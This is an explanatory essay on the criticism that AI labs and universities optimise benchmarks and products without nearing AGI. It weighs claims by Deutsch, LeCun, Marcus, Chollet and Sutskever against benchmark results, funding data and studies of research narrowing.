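# The criticism that AI laboratories and academic research are not progressing toward AGI, and the evidence for it

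## What the critics claim and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Several companies, including OpenAI, have said they intend to build it, and university researchers study much of the same technology. Some researchers argue that this work raises test scores and improves products but brings AGI little or no closer.

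People who make this criticism hold at least three different positions, which public arguments tend to conflate. The strong claim is that there has been no progress toward AGI. The middle claim is that progress is real but on a path that cannot reach AGI. The weak claim is that progress is real but overstated. The distinction matters because the same evidence can refute one claim without affecting another. For example, a model that finished a week of office work unaided would count against the claim that recent progress is overstated, but it would hardly change the mind of someone who thinks office work was never the hard part.

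### Narrow and general AI

A narrow system does one kind of task. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. A general system would apply what it had learned in one field to another and handle problems that nobody had prepared it for.

Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its competitors, fit neither description comfortably. One model can write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions, so it is not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. But a system can do many tasks without being able to handle new ones. DeepMind's MuZero learned 57 Atari games by practising each of them, and that practice did not enable it to play a 58th. Much of the dispute is about whether LLMs can handle new tasks or only do many familiar ones.

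A first working definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's Charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into two requirements: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and do that work without a person directing each action. The definition doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", and it doesn't cover how quickly a system learns or whether it can choose its own problems, which some critics care about most. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, lists other definitions, including one from 1997 with a military focus and a five-level scale that Google DeepMind published in 2023.

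### How laboratories build and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. The first stage of training, called pre-training, is text prediction on a very large scale. The developer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the network to predict each token from those before it. If the network assigned the actual next token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 for a token assigned a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for one assigned 0.01. The network learns grammar, history and arithmetic insofar as they lower the penalty, without anyone programming them in.

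Pre-training alone produces a system that continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as a question followed by a useful answer.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, and training strengthens the tendencies that led to accepted ones. This only works where a check is trustworthy and easy to run. For example, programmers can run code against tests, and mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Negotiations and business plans have no comparable check, so gains from this training may or may not carry over to them.

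In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, OpenAI credits the model's abilities to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend). The training run was OpenAI's largest to date and used more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For the first time, OpenAI also gave other AI models a significant role in supervising the training.

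Researchers compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OSWorld 2.0, for example, tests how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on it, and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into a small game-like environment without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments.

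A model takes such a test inside a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions while it works. The harness can affect the score as much as the model does. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The same model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which discards that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. Both scores are valid, and letting the model keep its reasoning is fair because human players also remember what they just tried. But the harness accounted for the 37-point difference, so a score means little without knowing which harness was used.

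### The strong claim: no progress

David Deutsch, a physicist at the University of Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, made the strong claim in a 2012 essay carried on the Oxford Martin School's website. He wrote that the field of AGI "has made no progress whatever" in its six decades. He argues from the laws of physics that AGI must be possible, but that the field lacks any understanding of what brains do when they create knowledge.

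That sentence is older than LLMs, so it would be unfair to read it as a verdict on Astra, though his reasons would still apply to it. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the summary of a talk listed under Deutsch and Siskin includes the points that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that an AI, considered as a program, is the opposite of AGI. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your* helps explain why. For Deutsch, human thinking is mainly choosing what to care about, and science is noticing a problem, guessing at explanations and criticising them. On this view, a system that turns prompts into better outputs is a better tool but is no closer to thinking.

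By Deutsch's standard, benchmark scores cannot refute his criticism, because someone other than the model always sets the task. He has, however, accepted one test. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a public conversation on 24 September 2025 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a future model that solves quantum gravity, the unfinished problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory. Deutsch agreed that such a model would convince him if it could also explain how it reached the solution.

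This makes his view refutable, but the test would detect AGI only after it had arrived. It doesn't show what partial progress would look like, and a person who claims there has been *no* progress needs some idea of what progress would be.

Another version of the strong claim does better on this point. Its proponents list research problems that they think must be solved to get from current systems to AGI, such as learning continually after training has ended, planning complex tasks in nested steps, and learning from a handful of examples. They say that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. A clear improvement on just one of these problems, even without a full solution, would refute the claim, provided that the critic had agreed beforehand on how to measure it.

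### The middle claim: real progress on the wrong path

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is the best-known proponent of the middle claim. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he considers LLMs a dead end. He left Meta to build world models, which are internal representations of how an environment works that a system can use to predict and plan.

LeCun likes to support this with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 set out in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes a token, the upper figure comes to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

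16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

A small child has taken in about as much raw data through sight as the largest models take in from text. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI, because it contains only a narrow and abstract part of what people know about the physical world.

The arithmetic is right, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while text is much less repetitive. People born blind also develop ordinary human intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes, though they do have touch, sound and movement. The conclusion, taken literally, is about training on text alone. Laboratories already add images and reinforcement learning, so it could be true that text is not enough without LLMs being a dead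 end.

A system built by the present method would refute the middle claim if it did something LeCun says such systems cannot do. He gave examples in a reply to Elon Musk on 22 November 2026, reported in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He pointed out that no car yet has level-5 autonomy (driving anywhere and in any conditions that a person could manage), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot can come close to what an 8-year-old does without prior training. Other users objected that the teenager brings 17 years of experience to the first lesson, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. The first objection is fair, although developers also have billions of hours of driving data, which no teenager has. The second does not answer LeCun's point, because a taxi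 service can operate with much less than level-5 autonomy.

It is harder to decide what "the path" includes. Suppose a laboratory joins a world model to an LLM and the resulting robot can tidy any kitchen. LeCun could say the world model he had called missing made the difference, and the laboratory could say it had always meant to add one. No result will settle who was right unless the critic names in advance which components belong to the present method.

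### The weak claim: real progress, overstated

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, gave a clear example of the weak claim after Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* that the organisations that maintain Lean and its library of proofs have full confidence in the result. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the achievement amazing but said the public had misread it. He wrote that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and a vast mathematical library, which have no counterpart in medicine or business. If AGI had arrived, he argued, nobody would have needed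 the mathematician.

He then compared the proof with Deep Blue's victory. If the comparison holds, the proof is a special-purpose feat that leads to little else, and so is hardly any progress toward AGI. This goes further than the weak claim requires, and moves the essay toward the strong one. He had been more careful six weeks earlier in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), where he wrote that the unreleased system behind a batch of new mathematical results might be a real step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of Lean with no generality. He thought outsiders could not tell, because OpenAI had not disclosed the procedure, the architecture or the failure rate.

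Other critics apply the weak claim to test scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, who noticed that OpenAI changed several of Astra's published figures after launch. The rate at which the model makes things up, for example, went from 4.2% to 2.0% and back. Reuel and Hardy attribute the changes to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, harnesses or computing budgets to get the best score. That is possible, but outsiders could not distinguish it from a clumsy correction. The article's comparison of OpenAI's results with those of an outside firm is more telling. OpenAI's own tables showed Astra 10% to 20% ahead of its predecessor, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its composite index.

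The weak claim is nearly impossible to refute as a general complaint, because someone is always exaggerating, but it is quite testable once critics specify which statement is overstated. If outside evaluators fix the harness beforehand and get the company's score, the charge of inflated testing fails for that score. If a model does comparably well in fields without automatic checks, and without an expert steering it, Marcus's objection fails too.

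### The dispute in December 2026

AI executives now speak as though AGI has arrived or soon will. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman ended the Astra briefing in September by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", but when they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Musk says that superintelligence is here, and Meta's Alexandr Wang says that it is arriving, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. On 1 December Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known to humanity, as Business Standard reported in *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, finds OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra,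 more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful. LeCun and Marcus both deny that AGI has arrived, but for different reasons. Marcus points to the need for a human guide, which bears directly on the autonomy that OpenAI's Charter demands. LeCun points to cars and robots, though a system could conceivably outperform people at "most" valuable work without being able to drive.

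## The case that laboratories and universities optimise tests and products

Critics who say that AI research is not getting closer to AGI have to explain why test scores keep rising. They usually say that researchers focus on raising the scores themselves and on building products, and that this takes time and money away from making systems more generally capable.

This argument relies on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A school funded according to its exam results will drill its pupils on past papers, and their results will improve faster than their knowledge. AI companies have a similar incentive because they advertise new models with benchmark scores.

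### How a score can rise faster than ability

Suppose a model's score on a benchmark is the sum of two parts:

score = *G* + *T*

*G* is general ability, which helps with any task, including tasks nobody has prepared the model for. *T* is test-specific skill, such as familiarity with the benchmark's format and types of question. Outsiders can see only the sum of *G* and *T*, not how much each contributes.

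A hypothetical laboratory has ten units of research effort a year. A unit spent on general methods adds 1 point to *G*, and a unit spent preparing for the benchmark adds 3 points to *T*. These figures are invented, but preparing for a known test is usually the easier way to raise a score on it. High scores attract customers and investors, so each year the laboratory moves more of its effort to benchmark preparation.

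| Year | Effort on general methods | Effort on the test | *G* | *T* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 | 44 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 43 | 21 | 64 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

The score rises by 14 points, then 20, then 26, while general ability rises by 8, then 5, then 2. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that progress was speeding up, when growth in general ability had almost stopped. A rival that spent all thirty units on general methods would have reached a *G* of 60, compared with 45, but would still be 30 points behind on the leaderboard. That gap might lead its managers to change course even if they thought the benchmark was silly.

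Nobody in this example cheats, and ability rises every year. The mechanism therefore supports the claim that progress is overstated. A critic who says there is no progress also has to show that *G* has stopped growing.

The example leaves out that practising for a test can teach skills that are useful elsewhere, just as a pupil who drills algebra for an exam also learns some algebra. Let *k* be the number of points that a unit of test preparation adds to general ability, *G*. The laboratory spent 15 units on the test over the three years, so with *k* = 0.5 its *G* would be 52.5 instead of 45. With *k* = 1 it would be 60, the same as the rival's, and the critics' objection would not apply. Much of the disagreement between critics and companies is about the size of *k*.

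A new test that is as hard as the old one but has unfamiliar content would separate *G* from *T*. If *k* were zero, the year-three model would score 90 on the old test and 45 on the new one.

### Training with the evaluations in mind

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, has described how companies might train test-specific skill into their models without intending to. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that nobody has to choose the data for pre-training, because the model gets all of it, but somebody has to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. Sutskever hears that every company has a team that builds such tasks and adds them to the training mix. Because staff want the model to do well on evaluations when it launches, he thinks they "inadvertently" look for training that would help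 with those evaluations.

This doesn't require any test question to leak into the training data. The practice tasks only have to resemble the test.

Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that current models are like the first, only more so. Developers collect every competitive programming problem they can find and then generate variations to get more. Patel joked that the real reward hacking is done by the human researchers. (Reward hacking is when a system finds a way to earn its reward without doing the intended job.)

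In terms of the worked example, Sutskever thinks that *T* is large and *k* is small. He offered this as one of two possible explanations for why models that pass very hard evaluations can also introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. The other was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. He had left OpenAI the year before, so his description of what companies do was partly hearsay, and he runs a competitor that has no product and benefits from the idea that products are a distraction. His remark is informed testimony about a plausible practice, but we can't infer from it how common the practice is.

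The evidence is firmer for at least one case. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft (2026) cite this as a warning sign in *The Benchmark Trap*, but concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard or impossible to prove. Sutskever's inadvertent version would be even harder to prove, because nobody would have knowingly done anything they could admit to.

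### Chollet's charge that OpenAI delayed AGI

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and the puzzles behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, said in a June 2024 interview with Patel that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said it had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research. He also said it had set off enthusiasm for LLMs, which he called an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI, and that they had absorbed resources that could have gone to other ideas.

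Chollet said that in 2015 and 2016 a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, but progress was faster because they explored more directions. He also said that a benchmark becomes popular when existing methods can already make some headway on it. One group gets a good result, others write papers to beat it, and the benchmark's reputation grows. ARC did not become popular this way because the methods available at the time did badly on it. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier who funds a prize for solving ARC's puzzles, said that very few people in his network had even heard of them.

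This adds to Goodhart's law. Researchers may prepare for the tests they have, but they also pick tests on which their current methods will show progress. Few people are then likely to run a benchmark that would reveal a missing ability. In a talk that August, summarised in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he went further and argued that LLMs' apparent progress in some of their weak areas came from superficial and brittle fixes. If so, that progress is another case of *T*.

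No calculation supports the figure of five to ten years. Checking it would require knowing what researchers would have discovered if ChatGPT had never become popular. Chollet's complaint about resources also assumes that the total is fixed, but much of the money came to AI because of LLMs. Suppose, hypothetically, that the total budget grew from 1 to 100 during the boom while the share for other methods fell from 50% to 5%. Funding for those methods would still have grown tenfold, so a shrinking share doesn't prove that anyone has less money. The complaint is more convincing about people than about money, because a gifted student who spends four years on LLMs can't spend them on something else.

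Chollet soon changed his assessment of what systems of this kind could do. In December 2024, he described OpenAI's o3 model as a "surprising and important step-function increase" in capabilities (Willison, 2024).

Sutskever offers a more modest explanation for why companies do similar things. Scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, is a low-risk investment because a company knows roughly what it will get. Telling researchers to come up with ideas is much riskier. He says the result is "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

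He also thinks a new idea needs less computing power than people assume. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, trained on two graphics processors. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, used more than 64. Patel pointed out, and Sutskever agreed, that the transformer didn't become famous immediately and that people adopted it because it kept working at larger and larger scales. So convincing others that an idea is good may take far more computing power than finding it, which would still favour the companies with the most processors.

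### Researchers who left to try other methods

Some well-known researchers have left over these complaints. LeCun is the clearest case, because he has said he left Meta over research priorities. Meta was developing world models, the kind of system he favours, but it "had to basically catch up with the industry on LLMs", he told WIRED, as quoted in eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*. He told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he could do the work faster, cheaper and better elsewhere. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the funding.

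David Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He had led or helped to lead work on AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and on several of its successors. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, explains Silver's view that human knowledge limits LLMs. They learn first from what people have written, and then from human evaluators who judge their answers. In 2016 AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that every expert commentator took for a mistake. Human evaluators would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Silver wants systems to learn by trial and error, so that human judgement does not limit what they can discover.

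This argument is somewhat weaker now that laboratories have turned to tasks with automatic checks. A proof checker accepts a strange-looking proof as long as every step is valid. Critics also point out that reinforcement learning, Silver's own approach, has done best in games with clear conditions for winning and has struggled in open-ended settings, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*.

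In April Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in the largest seed round (first major funding round) in European history. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that four more former DeepMind researchers had joined Silver by September. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, was founded in 2024 and says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. Other researchers who worked with Silver on AlphaGo and its successors founded Reflection AI.

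The departures are good evidence that some senior people believed they could pursue their ideas better outside the large companies. They are weaker evidence that the ideas are right, and people also leave for money, independence or the chance to run something. Kahn reports that Silver told friends he wanted to get back to the "awe and wonder" of the field's hardest problems, which he could have wanted even if DeepMind had given him plenty of freedom. Not every departing researcher rejects the usual method. Reflection AI is building an open-source model, and Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati co-founded, sells a platform for fine-tuning existing ones.

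### Secrecy about methods

The other half of Chollet's charge, that open publication has ended, is easier to check. Knoop noted in the same interview that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 contained no technical detail, and that Google's Gemini paper left out how the model handled very long inputs. He contrasted this with the open research that produced the transformer. Chollet added that large laboratories had tried the ARC puzzles and kept quiet about their bad results, but he offered no documentary evidence.

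Marcus applied the complaint to the mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026. He asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean used only at the end, or had gone back and forth with Lean until something passed. He also asked how OpenAI had trained the model and whether it had generated extra training data. He said such a report would never pass peer review.

OpenAI also withheld the failure rate, which matters for judging general ability. A hundred proofs from 120 attempted problems would suggest a system that can usually do mathematics, while a hundred from 50,000 would suggest one that occasionally succeeds and needs a checker to identify its correct proofs. The proofs would be equally valid in both cases, but only the first system would be much use in a field without a checker. OpenAI did consult an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the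 Institute for Advanced Study, which may have improved the release, but other researchers can't learn how the system works from advice on publication.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to build on a discovery or find out whether it is general, but the discovery is still real inside the company. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a laboratory is much closer to AGI than its publications suggest or further away than its announcements suggest.

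The new start-ups have not solved the problem. When Patel asked Sutskever what would let a model learn as reliably as a person, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. A survey by *The Economist*, cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, found that only slightly more than half of such companies had published any code, often as research demonstrations. In 2024 Chollet and Knoop tried a different remedy by putting more than $1 million into a prize for solving the ARC puzzles and requiring winners to publish their solutions or papers.

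### The older complaint inside universities

Universities adopted benchmarks partly to correct a habit of overpromising. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) recounts that researchers at the time promised to solve problems such as translation and object recognition within a few months or years, and did not come close.

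In a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues would give part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND and then convince themselves that it understood. He suggested giving it a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. He also wanted researchers to publish careful accounts of their failures.

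The US defence research agency DARPA paid for much of this work and needed to know whether it was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what researchers now call the common task framework. Everyone works on the same concrete problem with the same public training data, and the organisers score each system on data it has not seen. This answered McDermott's criticism well, because a program's name doesn't affect its score. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase they take from Moritz Hardt. To justify a new algorithm, its inventor generally has to beat the best existing score.

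Researchers needed concrete problems to work on, and general intelligence is not one. In 1995 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, described how AI had moved from general problem-solving programs to specialised ones that performed well in a single area. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) he argued that a human-level AI would be able to do most of the jobs that people do for pay, and that building a special-purpose system for each job was the wrong way to get there. He wanted researchers to build one system that started with limited but well-chosen abilities and that people could teach to do any of those jobs.

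Ben Goertzel and others set up a separate community for people who wanted to work directly on general intelligence. He and Cassio Pennachin edited the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which helped to spread the term. An annual conference followed in 2008, and Chollet gave his August 2024 talk there. Participants at the conference called what nearly everyone else in the field was doing "narrow AI".

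*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), by Peter Voss and Mlađan Jovanović, extends the complaint to the era of LLMs. It argues that almost nobody has worked on AGI in a focused way, that such work has had little money or publicity, and that purely statistical methods are unlikely to produce a system that learns on its own and adapts as people do. Voss runs a company that sells an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

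AI research can be faulted both for making ambitious claims without proper measurement, as McDermott complained, and for doing well-measured work that lacks ambition, as Nilsson and his successors complained. The AGI community has had about twenty years to show that its approach works better, and it has produced nothing with the breadth of an LLM. Its members can correctly reply that they had a tiny fraction of the money.

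### Whether academic research has narrowed

Branford and Kraft make the current version of the argument. A leading score brings a laboratory citations, prestige and trust, and as competitive models become more expensive, those rewards go increasingly to rich companies. Smaller groups either compete on the companies' terms or lose influence. This can happen without anyone behaving badly, because each decision to compete is defensible on its own. They conclude that benchmarking may narrow the directions of research, but they do not measure whether it has.

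In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos used software to sort AI preprints by topic and calculated how varied the topics were each year. They found that this variety had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered less varied topics than academic papers and had more influence. Company researchers also concentrated on the forms of deep learning that need the most data and computing power.

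*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) tracked which datasets machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. It found that researchers working on a given task were concentrating on fewer datasets over time, and that twelve institutions had created the datasets behind more than half of all recorded uses. If those datasets leave out an important ability, many papers will leave it out too.

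Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson report in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020, and that the share of the largest models built by companies rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. An academic who wants to study one of the largest models therefore usually has to use a company's, with whatever access the company allows. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that recruiting by the start-ups is also drawing promising students out of universities, and gives the example of Ben Spector, who took leave from his Stanford PhD to found a company called Flapping Airplanes.

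Because of these studies, the complaint about universities is better supported than the complaint about companies. But the studies' data end in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT, so they cannot test Chollet's claim about how its success affected the field. The studies also don't show that narrowing is bad. A field will narrow when researchers find that one method works much better than the rest, as deep learning did, at least for language. To show harm, a critic would need an example of a promising approach that researchers dropped for lack of support and that later worked. Deep learning is one example, since it was out of fashion for years, and this is a reason to doubt that today's neglected methods deserve to be ignored.

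### What tests and products contribute

Benchmarks have also led to important discoveries. Since 1994 biologists have run a competition called CASP, in which teams predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold did far better on it than any earlier method, and two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024. Optimising for this test produced valuable science because the test closely matched the problem that biologists wanted to solve. However, predicting protein structures is a narrow task, so this success doesn't show that optimising for tests would produce general ability.

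Defenders of the companies also say that products pay for research. Patel put this to Sutskever, citing public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend about $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting the cost of serving users. Safe Superintelligence had raised only $3 billion in total at the time. Sutskever replied that large companies spend much of their research money on product features and split the rest among many projects, so the gap in funding for basic research is much smaller than it looks. He may be right, but he gave no figures to support this.

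It is also unclear how much the products pay for. LeCun argues that AI companies lose money and that investors are funding most people's use of their services, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026). SpaceX's AI business, which includes Musk's xAI, made an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A popular product may still persuade investors to pay for the research, but if they lose patience, both the research and the product will be at risk.

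A better argument for products is that they expose failures. Patel said he couldn't think of another field of engineering where people had made something safe mainly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes now crash less often per mile, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used these things, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. A model that serves millions of people is used in many situations that no test designer thought of, which should make it harder to rely on skills that only help on tests. Sutskever largely agreed. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, and that this might change his company's plan to go straight to superintelligence.

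Programming tools are the most interesting case because *k* might be large for them. To fix a fault in a big program, a model has to form and test hypotheses, keep track of what it has tried and revise its hypotheses. Those skills could be useful in many kinds of work. Laboratories also use AI in their own research, so a better programming tool might speed up the search for better methods. Junhyuk Oh, one of the researchers who joined Ineffable, had already used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. If the tools help in this way, some of the work that a laboratory puts into them also advances general methods, even if its motive is commercial. These are reasons to expect carry-over, but Sutskever's bug-swapping example is a reason to doubt it. Estimating *k* requires evidence about what the models do outside programming.

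### Whether other methods can get money

The start-ups that make the large companies look bad are also evidence against Chollet's claim that LLMs take all the resources. LeCun and Silver each raised more than $1 billion for methods other than the industry's main one, within months of starting and without a product.

The total depends heavily on which companies count as neolabs, as the press calls them. The *Economist* survey that Singh cites identified 29 founded over two years, with a combined $23 billion. The investment firm Leonis Capital, whose report appears in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), counted 119 since 2024, with $94.3 billion. Its count includes companies working on robotics, world models and AI for science, but also on conventional frontier models, so not all of that money supports alternatives. For comparison, Mint puts the total for all American AI start-ups at $222 billion in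 2025 alone.

Leonis Capital also found that investors often value these companies as if they were bidding for staff, based on who founded the company, who has agreed to join and how much other investors want to take part. A biotechnology company has to get through clinical trials, and each result gives investors a reason to pay more or walk away, whereas a neolab can go years with only occasional visible signs of progress. The funding shows that a famous researcher with an unusual idea can raise money. An unknown researcher with the same idea may not be able to, although Spector's Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million when he was 25.

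These companies will face DARPA's old question of how to tell whether they are making progress. Most will presumably use some kind of benchmark and then be tempted, like everyone else, to optimise for it.

### How laboratories divide their effort

Nobody appears to have measured how AI companies divide their work between general methods, test preparation and products. The spending estimate Patel quoted covers all experiments, and an experiment could belong to any of the three. Sutskever's account of training teams comes from conversations, and Chollet's estimate of the delay is a guess.

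Even the companies might find the division hard to make, because one training task can raise a benchmark score, improve a product and teach a general skill at the same time. A company could more easily count and report what share of its reinforcement learning tasks its staff had modelled on public benchmarks, or how much computing power went to methods other than LLMs, without revealing how any of those methods work.

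## The case that the current method cannot produce general intelligence

A laboratory that stopped preparing for benchmarks and put all its effort into general ability could still fail if LLMs are the wrong kind of system. LeCun, Marcus and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, all think LLMs are the wrong kind, but they disagree about what is missing. LeCun thinks it is knowledge of the physical world learned through the senses, Marcus thinks it is explicit symbols and rules, and Sutton thinks it is goals and learning from experience.

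### LeCun's argument that errors compound

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. In March 2024 LeCun argued, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers, and that these chances add up. If each step fails independently with probability *e*, the probability that *n* steps all succeed is

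(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.001, this is about 37% for *n* = 1,000 and below 1% for *n* = 5,000. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it depends on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of each other, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption", but the assumption about recovery matters most.

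Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and a model on the wrong track detects and corrects its mistake with probability *r*. In the long run, the chance that the model is on the right track at any step is *r*/(*r* + *e*). If *e* is still 0.001 and *r* is 0.05, so that a correction takes twenty steps on average, this chance is about 98% after both 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

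Some errors are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in a hundred is permanent, the model has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a permanent error, but only a 37% chance of getting through 100,000. So error correction slows LeCun's exponential decline, in this example by a factor of a hundred, but doesn't stop it.

LeCun described a real weakness. Language models train on text that people wrote, but when they generate text, they have to continue from their own output, including its mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* measured this effect in 2022 and found that errors accumulated in the language models of the time. When a model always chose the most probable next token, the effect added more than 70% to its errors.

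The decline may also be gentler than the formula predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most tokens are easy once the context is clear, and that errors are concentrated in a few important ones. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains 30 important tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are always correct. The whole answer is then correct 74% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had a 1% chance of error. An answer can also be good enough without matching a reference word for word, so *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts any output within a set distance of the reference as acceptable.

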